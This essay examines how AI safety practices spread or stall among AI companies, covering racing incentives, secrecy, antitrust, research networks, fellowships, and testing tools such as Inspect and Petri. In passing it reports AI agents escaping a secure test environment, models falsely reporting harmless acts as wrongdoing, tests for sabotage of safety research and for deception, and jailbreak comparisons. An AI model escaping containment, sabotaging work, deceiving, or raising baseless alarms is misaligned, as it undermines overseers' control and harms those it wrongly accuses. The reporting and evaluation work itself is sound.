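Unlike these teams, real companies release one AI system after another, so a company that cuts corners today may face a less cooperative rival next time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the racing model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. That would be true of an engineered pandemic. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different racing model, in which the developer that ignores safety bears the risk. This fits an AI system that deletes a customer's files, because its developer would lose business. Companies therefore have more reason of their own to prevent everyday failures than catastrophes.

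Researchers still disagree about how far the dilemma applies to AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage, everyone shares the catastrophe, and the players race however large the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because it increases the risks, its rewards may be smaller than people think, and it makes opponents more likely to race as well. In the two-company example, the company that skips the test hopes for 54 percent, but if the other responds by skipping too, both end up with 40 percent. This argument is stronger when companies can see and respond to what their rivals do. Since µ and *e* have no obvious real-world measure, nobody can calculate from the model whether a given company will test.

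### Fear of leaks

Companies could ease the dilemma by teaching one another to test faster. They may refuse because, as Boschma argued, close competitors have a lot to fear from leaks and little to learn from each other. In AI, knowledge about safety is also hard to separate from knowledge about performance. To explain why a test underestimated a model, an engineer may have to reveal how the company trained it.

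Recent evidence of this fear comes from Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. A rival can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't retrace the judgment behind them, which is the hardest part of such an assessment to learn.

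This is close to the most sensitive subject an evaluator could study, so companies probably hide less about ordinary safety tests. A company can explain how it recruited experts for a biological-weapons test without revealing how to train a better model. Outside evaluators are also a partial solution. Anthropic says it gives them deep access because it can't publish some information relevant to its safety work, either because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The evaluators can then publish their evidence and conclusions, which tells rivals more than they would learn if nothing were published, though less than full publication would.

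### Findings that stay inside companies

Companies can also keep findings to themselves because publishing them would hurt sales or attract regulators. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for signs of this in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

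The companies were still publishing safety research. It made up a somewhat larger share of their papers than of the universities', and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for it than any of the six universities. But company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or invented facts.

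Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to study these problems have financial reasons to play them down, and that they increasingly keep research findings internal. This makes it harder for safety practices to spread to the many businesses that build products on a leading company's model. These products may lack the protections in the company's own app, and the businesses are responsible for adding their own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many do so or how well the protections work, so a business that wants to copy a good method has little evidence to guide it.

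The comparison with universities weakens the case against the companies. If commercial motives were the main reason for neglecting real-world use, university researchers should have filled the gap, but they had not. Strauss and colleagues would answer that universities lack the data to do so. A count of published papers can't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out whatever companies chose not to publish. The study also excluded system cards, in which companies report many of their safety tests.

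The pattern is fairly encouraging for the practices discussed here, because companies do publish safety research on dangerous-capability testing. Secrecy explains slow progress on monitoring models after release better than it explains any delay in the spread of testing.

### What outsiders can reach

Universities could develop better practices for everyone if they could try them on the most capable models. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies that build these models have records of how people use them, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the models' behavior, and the results of internal evaluations. Without these, outsiders can hardly check a company's claims about safety. Partnerships between companies and universities typically come with tight limits on access, and the company must approve what the researchers publish.

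Money is another obstacle. Few university groups can afford the computing power to train a model as large as those of the leading companies, so a group that invents a safeguard may be able to test it only on a much smaller one. A company that wants to use the safeguard then has to trust the result or repeat the work.

Legal risk discourages outsiders from testing models and companies from sharing records. An outsider who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use, and could lose access or face a legal claim. A company that hands over records may supply evidence to people who are suing it. Strauss and colleagues think systems for giving outsiders access will probably need liability safe harbors, rules that protect people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions.

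By late 2026 a few evaluators had much better access than this. Anthropic had given METR's team employee-like access, was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic looks for evaluators who have expertise in advanced models and own no shares in the company they evaluate. METR could also reveal whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material, which gave it more freedom than an evaluator has when the company approves every publication.

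But Anthropic chooses these organizations, so the barrier is now lower for a few established evaluators than for newcomers who might improve on their methods. A doctoral student with a promising new test, for example, isn't entitled to the same access. She can start with models whose weights are public, but she can't tell whether her test would work on a closed model with different abilities, or with the filters its developer has built around it.

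### Antitrust law and the missing agreement

In the two-company example, an agreement to test would make both companies better off. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so the companies could be taken to court for making this one.

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies about safety, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, alleging antitrust violations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want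 to represent paying subscribers nationwide and say a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

The plaintiffs object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," Huamani reports. They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption. In the example, their position would leave each company free to test alone, which is the choice that hurts it most.

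The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and much of its evidence consists of public statements, but it may still make executives more careful about praising a rival's proposal. Some cooperation had already begun before it was filed. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting, and three days before the lawsuit, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were working together on safety.

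The request for legal protection drew suspicion in Washington, but also some support. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption through Congress. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the effort "moat-digging," a term for shutting out competitors, in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The same article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for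 conversations that Amodei had proposed in his essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

Antitrust experts were less hostile to cooperation. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them whether the law should specially protect companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Companies can already ask these agencies for a business review letter or an advisory opinion on a plan. One expert wanted prompt answers to such requests, and pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

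Another expert pointed out that antitrust agencies weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and a safer world is not obviously a competitive benefit. The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. On this reading, companies that agree to delay their models can't rely on good motives as a legal defense. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law.

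New guidance may be coming, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the two agencies were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

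Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint delay, but it gives companies little excuse for not adopting almost any other safety practice. A company can run a test, copy a published method or invite an evaluator in without a rival's agreement. If a government requires all companies to test, they don't need to agree among themselves either.

### The joint statement on cryptography

Two of the companies in the lawsuit acted together in public less than three months after it began. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their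 most capable models, and neither would publish its methods. Both were also strengthening their models' safeguards to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This joint statement is a counterexample to the claim that rivalry prevents competitors from following the same safety practice. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls it "rare," and the companies that issued it had good reason to be careful about appearing to coordinate.

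However, the practice was unusually easy for them to share. Keeping a discovery private does not delay any product. The companies also rely on cryptography, and are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The government was already involved, so they had the kind of official mediator Amodei had asked for. The new safeguards could inconvenience some customers who do legitimate security work, but both companies were adding them, which limits the advantage either could gain by leaving them out.

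The companies were also unwilling to give up the research itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noted that American laboratories "are not the only research labs." This is the reasoning of the racing model, in which a company that stops alone gives something up and achieves little if others will continue anyway.

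In this case, secrecy was the safety practice. Publishing the methods might have helped other developers check what their own models could do, but it would also have helped attackers. Other developers can adopt the practice of reporting such findings privately without knowing what was found in this case.

Rivals had cooperated on security before. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" against AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They urged organizations to strengthen their defenses, which doesn't require any AI company to hold back a model.

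### Which practices should stall

In the racing model, a company has a reason to avoid a practice only if the practice slows the company down. A practice that saves money or trouble should spread without any agreement between companies, because each company gains from it whatever its rivals do.

| Practice | Effect on release | What the company gains | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a long laboratory study | Delays it | Little, unless the study finds a serious problem | Stalls |
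| Pausing development at a danger threshold | Delays it | Little, if rivals continue | Stalls |
| Securing a model's weights | Little delay | Protection for valuable property | Spreads |
| Filtering dangerous requests | Allows it to go ahead | Fewer scandals and legal claims | Spreads |
| Keeping a dangerous discovery private | None | Protection for its own systems | Spreads |

Companies' written frameworks roughly fit this pattern. More of them cover the security of model weights than conditions for halting development, and several companies have since weakened their promises to pause.

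Some companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), includes a section on steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily toward the principles he wanted in law. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September 2026 after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. These cases count against the strict claim that no company will accept a delay unless its rivals do.

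These examples count less against a milder version of the view. A company whose agents escape faces lawsuits, angry regulators and damage to its own systems, so OpenAI had a self-interested reason to stop and fix the problem. In the model, a company with a clear lead can also be more cautious than one that is barely ahead, which matches Anthropic's promise to delay in some circumstances if it has such a lead. A harder test of the milder version would be a long delay by a company that was about to lose its lead and had little to fear from its own model's failure.

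Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why practices that take little effort stall. Publishing a safety framework doesn't delay a model, and a company can write a modest one in a few weeks. Yet several of the companies that promised one in Seoul missed the deadline. They may have seen little to gain from it, or had nobody on staff to write it. An antitrust exemption or a truce between the leading companies would solve neither problem.

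## Whether research ties connect those who would have to adopt

A company with nobody on staff who can write a safety framework or run a difficult test could learn from people elsewhere who can. According to the closeness view, such learning follows existing ties. It therefore requires ties between companies, universities and fields of research, including some that reach people with a say over releases.

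### Joint papers between companies and universities

Researchers at companies and universities write many AI papers together. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by the authors' employers. Of the papers the model couldn't classify, they checked 50 from each year by hand and applied the proportions to the rest. Their estimates imply that 25 to 28 percent of each year's papers had authors from both a company and a university.

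Maganur and Kejriwal also compared how often university and company authors write papers together with how often they would by chance. Suppose 70 percent of authors work at universities and 30 percent at companies, and each paper has five authors picked at random. Then 17 percent of papers (0.7^5) would have only university authors and 0.2 percent (0.3^5) only company authors, so about 83 percent would be mixed. If 25 percent are actually mixed, the index is 25/83, or 0.30. An index of 1 would mean that the two groups write together as often as they would by chance. In most months, the index was between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the researchers reassigned the unclear papers.

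Random mixing is a demanding standard, because people in any field write mostly with colleagues. The trend over time is more informative, because the mixed share barely changed while the average paper grew from 4.4 to 5.5 authors. That growth should have made mixed teams more common even without any change in preferences.

The share of AI papers that involve collaboration with industry depends on which papers one counts. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts it at about 25 percent in general AI, but only 11.4 percent in machine learning from 2020 to 2024. Maganur and Kejriwal put it at about 20 percent for machine learning.

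Many of these ties may also involve only a few joint papers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a network that links a company and a university only if they wrote more than five papers together. Google and Meta are missing from it, although both published many joint papers. They probably spread those papers over many partners, which would give any one university few chances to pick up unwritten know-how.

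All of this concerns AI research in general. A joint paper on image recognition gives nobody a chance to learn a dangerous-capability test.

### A map of AI safety

In 2026, social science doctoral students at Columbia University posted a draft map of who writes AI safety papers with whom, and asked readers to check it. The map covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Each paper adds a tie between every two of its authors, with a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1) for a paper with *n* authors. Each tie therefore has a weight of 1 for a two-author paper and one-third for a ten-author paper. This keeps papers with long author lists from dominating the map.

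More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Authors with more than one affiliation make up less than 10 percent of that network, but more than 60 percent of its members above the 75th percentile of betweenness, the measure on which Carl and Dina scored highest. Most of them moved between sectors in mid-career.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institutions, but elite universities ranked far above them on a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are. The students concluded that the companies are surprisingly insular. They compared AI safety to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

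The result about brokers is partly an artifact of the method. Someone with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because all of their co-authors are directly tied to one another. Most people need at least two papers to show two affiliations. People with several affiliations would therefore have above-average betweenness even if changing jobs did not improve their connections.

The brokers are a smaller group than "above the 75th percentile" suggests. Fewer than 182 authors can have several affiliations, so no more than about 300 can be above the cutoff, well short of a quarter of the network. That is possible only if a great many authors have the same score, presumably zero.

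Readers objected to the choice of papers. The students had picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers and following prominent researchers and expert reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and materials recommended by a research center at Berkeley. The map may therefore show whom those experts read. One reader pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a single paper in the collection.

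Another reader thought the collection missed work from fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. MATS, the largest fellowship he listed, had contributed to about 185 papers. He guessed that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar programs would produce a collection of 400 to 500 papers. Fellowship mentors come from other institutions, which might help explain why universities look so central.

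The students replied that they had avoided keywords because these could distort the picture of such a fragmented field. They planned to repeat the analysis with a larger collection. They also agreed that a fellowship's paper could look like a university's if a fellow lists her graduate school as her affiliation. They had left out citations because a citation can mean many things and is hard to weigh by age in a fast-moving field.

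The companies' insularity fits the broader evidence on joint papers, but the ranking of universities above companies could change once the fellowship papers are added. The map also doesn't show who inside a company has a say over releases.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, while AI safety researchers concentrate on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Each field has methods the other could use. Ethics researchers have experience auditing products and working with the people those products affect, and safety researchers have experience attacking models to find weaknesses.

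Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their network of authors includes only the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

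Homophily was 83.1 percent, meaning that about five in six co-authorship ties stayed within one field. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each field's share but only once in the total. For every 100 ties between the fields, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, are within one field. If people with the same numbers of ties had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 percent of ties would have stayed within one field.

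This arithmetic allows for only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed. They must have left these 2,328 people out of the homophily figures or assigned each of them to either safety or ethics. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. If they were assigned, many ties "within safety" would involve people who have also worked on ethics. Either way, the 83.1 percent figure is a poor guide to how isolated the typical researcher is.

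The labels are rough as well. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, then scored each author the same way across all their papers. Someone with one paper on reward hacking and another on facial recognition counts as mixed, which seems right. But "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so word choice can also make a paper look mixed. In a test on 225 hand-labeled papers, the keywords caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model then removed most irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined each remaining paper's field.

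Roytburg and Miller also looked for brokers by finding the shortest path between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, lay on 88.1 percent of these paths. (The abstract and the version they published in July 2026 both attribute the bridging to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results concern authors.) They then removed the best-connected authors to see how much the network depended on them.

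They compared the results with two artificial networks. In one, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same people. In the other, they rewired the ties at random but kept each person's number of ties the same.

| Authors removed | Ties within one field | Paths through the top 5%, real network | Same, labels shuffled | Same, ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
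| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the best-connected authors raised homophily, which reached 90.7 percent after 400 removals, so these people did connect the fields more than others did. But the network depends on a small elite almost as much when the labels are random, so most of that dependence comes from a few academics having very many co-authors, not from a split between safety and ethics. After 200 removals, the top group's share of paths had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's description of the real network as extremely fragile, with connectivity that fell much faster than in the artificial networks.

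The distance between the fields is modest too. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if field labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics could, so on this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

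Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly to avoid counting papers twice. The omission probably affects safety more than ethics, because safety researchers often publish outside conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and examined whether and how papers discussed the other field instead of who wrote them. They classed 95.4 percent of the 3,555 papers as disengaged, 72 papers as placing the two fields' concerns side by side without really combining them, 59 as combining them, and 32 as attacking the other field's approach.

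A good paper on one technical problem may have no reason to discuss ethics, so it can easily be labeled "disengaged." Still, 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers' own judgments matched them only moderately at first. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's explanations and revised some of their judgments.

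The same analysis found considerable overlap in the problems the fields work on, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance. At least one practice seems to have spread between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list model cards, short documents that describe a model's uses and limits, among the auditing methods developed in ethics. AI companies' system cards closely resemble model cards. However, a company can easily copy a document format without knowing anyone who invented it.

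### Methods that researchers don't share

Some safety practices require skills from a field in which most AI safety researchers have no training. In an uplift study, for example, testers give some people access to a model and others none, then compare how well the two groups do on a task. This can show more directly than a benchmark whether a model helps novices, but it requires skill in recruiting people and designing realistic tasks.

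Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026). Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than researchers in governance or in the social side of AI. Compared with the social researchers, they also saw less advantage in studies of people and reported more uncertainty about how to run them.

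Bo and colleagues think this has already weakened uplift studies. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long worked on making laboratory tasks resemble real ones, but people running uplift studies rarely draw on their work. One governance researcher described existing trials of people working with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed." An ethicist said it was hard to connect experts on the human side of AI with people who wanted their help.

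Better contacts would remove only some of the obstacles. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the greatest barrier to human research (2.6), followed by funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and a lack of collaborators (1.7). One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Supervisors were also an obstacle. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" the work they thought important while making it look like ordinary AI research.

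Bo and colleagues all have experience with human studies, so they have some stake in the conclusion. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, so the rest of the field may be more divided than this sample. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so it is unclear how much these barriers matter inside the companies that control releases.

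### People who change jobs

Researchers who change employers take along know-how that no joint paper records, as some of the laser builders in Collins's study did. AI researchers move often, and much of the recent movement among the leading companies has been toward Anthropic. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Several more OpenAI staff had followed by July 2026, according to Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 and Noam Shazeer left it for OpenAI. Jumper and Shazeer are known for scientific and technical breakthroughs, so their moves may spread methods for building models more than methods for testing them.

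Safety staff also leave for organizations that monitor the companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition leads every leading company to invest too little in safety. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Such moves could greatly help outside evaluators, because former employees know which records to ask for, but they also remove a safety advocate from the company.

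Noncompete clauses can delay researchers from taking their methods to another company. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months. AI changes so quickly that a method for testing models may be out of date by the time the researcher who knows it can start the new job.

These individual cases are better evidence of where people went than of what they brought with them. The clearest link between a person and a practice is Karnofsky, who worked on safety frameworks with METR before he rewrote Anthropic's. But Anthropic already had its policy before he took charge of it, so he didn't introduce the practice there. People who bring a practice into a company can also bring arguments for weakening it, and the version Karnofsky wrote dropped the commitment to pause.

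Joe Carlsmith's move is a smaller example. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the constitution of Claude, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave. He had spent years at a funder studying risks from advanced AI, which is directly relevant to his new work. His move is good evidence that ideas can move with people, though it doesn't show that Anthropic tests its models differently as a result.

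### Fellowships, funders and the Bay Area

Fellowships deliberately create ties between researchers. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and some 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. That year it began running three cohorts a year, with the autumn one based mainly in Berkeley and London. Three cohorts of 120 could train about 360 people a year.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 218 of them from MATS. About one in five had done at least one other fellowship, so the programs share many people. The compiler estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. He made this estimate quickly and partly by eye. Because it excludes those safety teams, it does not measure how many fellows the companies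 hire overall.

A MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 is more detailed but can't settle the question either. In its table of 106 alumni, 83 to 100 percent of each cohort are at AI safety organizations and 50 to 100 percent are at leading AI companies, but the summary below the table gives 50 to 80 percent or more for safety organizations. Responding was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more willing to respond.

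Alumni's answers about what they gained are more useful. They mentioned increased research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS interprets this as a sign that connections and credentials matter more than skill. Those answers do have more mentions combined, but skill is the most common single answer, and a company needs skill to run a difficult test.

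Fellowships have also helped create evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and says the group "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He is a former MATS fellow and now a mentor there, and MATS quotes him in its recruitment material, so the remark is a testimonial. If he is right, a single fellowship did more to spread testing than many joint papers, because an evaluator can work with several companies at once.

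A shared funder can connect groups that have never written a paper together. The funder hears from all of them and can ask one to adopt what worked for another. There is little evidence that this has spread any particular safety practice. Grant conditions can also fail, as the Japanese health ministry's rule on trial registration seems to have done. Funders more clearly influence what researchers study. Bo and colleagues argue that grants worded around technical AI safety, including programs from OpenAI and the British institute, discourage researchers from proposing studies of people. If most groups depend on the same few funders, they may all neglect the same methods, which is a form of lock-in.

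Location probably strengthens these other ties. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR and MATS are across the bay in Berkeley. A MATS fellow in Berkeley can meet a mentor, a future employer and an evaluator in the same week. Toobaee and colleagues found that distance made joint papers much less likely, but in the Bay Area it is hard to separate the effect of being close by from the effects of everything else people there have in common. MATS could randomly assign willing fellows to its Berkeley or London site and later compare which testing methods they used and where they worked.

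### What a few brokers can carry

These ties are enough to spread news. Almost everyone on the Columbia map can reach almost everyone else, and one broker is enough to make a new testing method known at a company. But a burdensome practice that spreads by complex contagion needs reinforcement from several contacts before people adopt it.

A broker with a hundred contacts still counts as only one adopter for each of them. So when many of the paths between two groups run through the same few people, counting the paths overstates how much encouragement anyone receives.

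Hiring can increase the number of adopters a whole team knows, which joint papers usually don't do. Suppose Carl's company hires Dina, who already uses a demanding new test, and everyone there works with her. Ada, Bo and Carl now each know one adopter, but if they each need to know two before they take up the test, nothing changes. If the company also hires Emil, who uses the test too, all three know two adopters and take it up. One broker could not have this effect, even if the broker knew everyone. By this reasoning, a fellowship that places several alumni on the same team should spread demanding practices better than one that scatters them, although scattering them would spread news faster.

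A head of safety with the authority to delay a release can make up for a small safety staff, but the company then depends on one person keeping both the job and the authority. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Whether a practice survives such a change depends on how many of the remaining staff know how to do it and on whether the new vice president wants it done.

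## Whether tools and outside evaluators carry practices without close ties

A company may lose a testing practice when its head of safety leaves. The practice would be more likely to survive if programmers built part of it into free software, which any company could download without knowing the people who wrote it. A company could also invite outside evaluators to bring the rest. If either approach works well, practices can spread between groups that barely know each other, and close ties matter less than their advocates think.

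### What Inspect and Petri do

Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a rule for scoring the answers. In a hacking test, for example, the model might have to find a secret phrase on a small computer network. Inspect gives the model a command line inside a sealed-off environment, shows it the output of each command, and checks whether its final answer contains the phrase.

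The user gets all this ready-made, along with connections to models from most major developers, limits on time and computing, and a viewer for reading what the model did at each step. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than a hundred tests written by other people.

The user still has to decide which tests matter and how hard to push the model. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a difficult task on each try, 50 tries would give it a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Inspect can run the test with one try or 50, and the user has to judge which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The user also has to read enough of the logs to notice when a model failed only because a tool was broken.

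Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a tool to look for bad behavior in AI models, such as deception or flattery, rather than dangerous skills. The user describes a situation in a few plain sentences, for example that the model being tested finds signs of fraud at the company where it works. An AI model called the auditor then plays the people and software in that situation, and can back up and try another approach if a conversation leads nowhere. Another model, the judge, reads the conversations and scores them on qualities such as honesty.

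Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. A user who looked only at how often a model reported wrongdoing could have mistaken this for good judgment. Petri saves a great deal of labor, but someone still has to invent realistic situations, read the conversations and check whether the judge's scores make sense.

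### Who has taken them up

METR provides some of the best evidence that Inspect has spread, because it gave up its own testing platform, Vivaria. In January 2026, it reported that it had moved its main measurements of models' abilities to Inspect. Apollo Research had announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect. NIST, the American standards agency, published a version of a test for AI agent hijacking that runs on Inspect.

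The British institute provides the most useful evidence on Petri. In a 2026 case study, its researchers built on Petri to test whether models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They had to write their own addition to make the simulated company realistic enough.

All of these users already had ties to the people who made the tools. METR's funders include the British institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and the institute's staff had tried Petri before its release. The users were also already expert testers, so their choices show that good software saves experienced people work, but not that it can replace experience.

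A direct comparison would be easy to arrange. An experienced team and a team of newcomers could use Inspect to run the same test on the same public model, without talking to each other. If the newcomers got much lower scores, the gap would roughly measure the know-how that the software leaves out.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, in what OpenAI (2025) called a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation." OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on August 27.

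In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions that tend to elicit made-up facts, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic mostly used long, simulated conversations about high-stakes situations. In those, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, VentureBeat reports, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with dangerous requests.

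The exercise needed very little contact, because neither company had to teach the other how to run a test. Each learned how its models did on the other's tests and could then investigate the weak spots itself. Anthropic thought comparing notes was especially useful for simulated situations, because "no single research team can explore the full space" of ideas for them.

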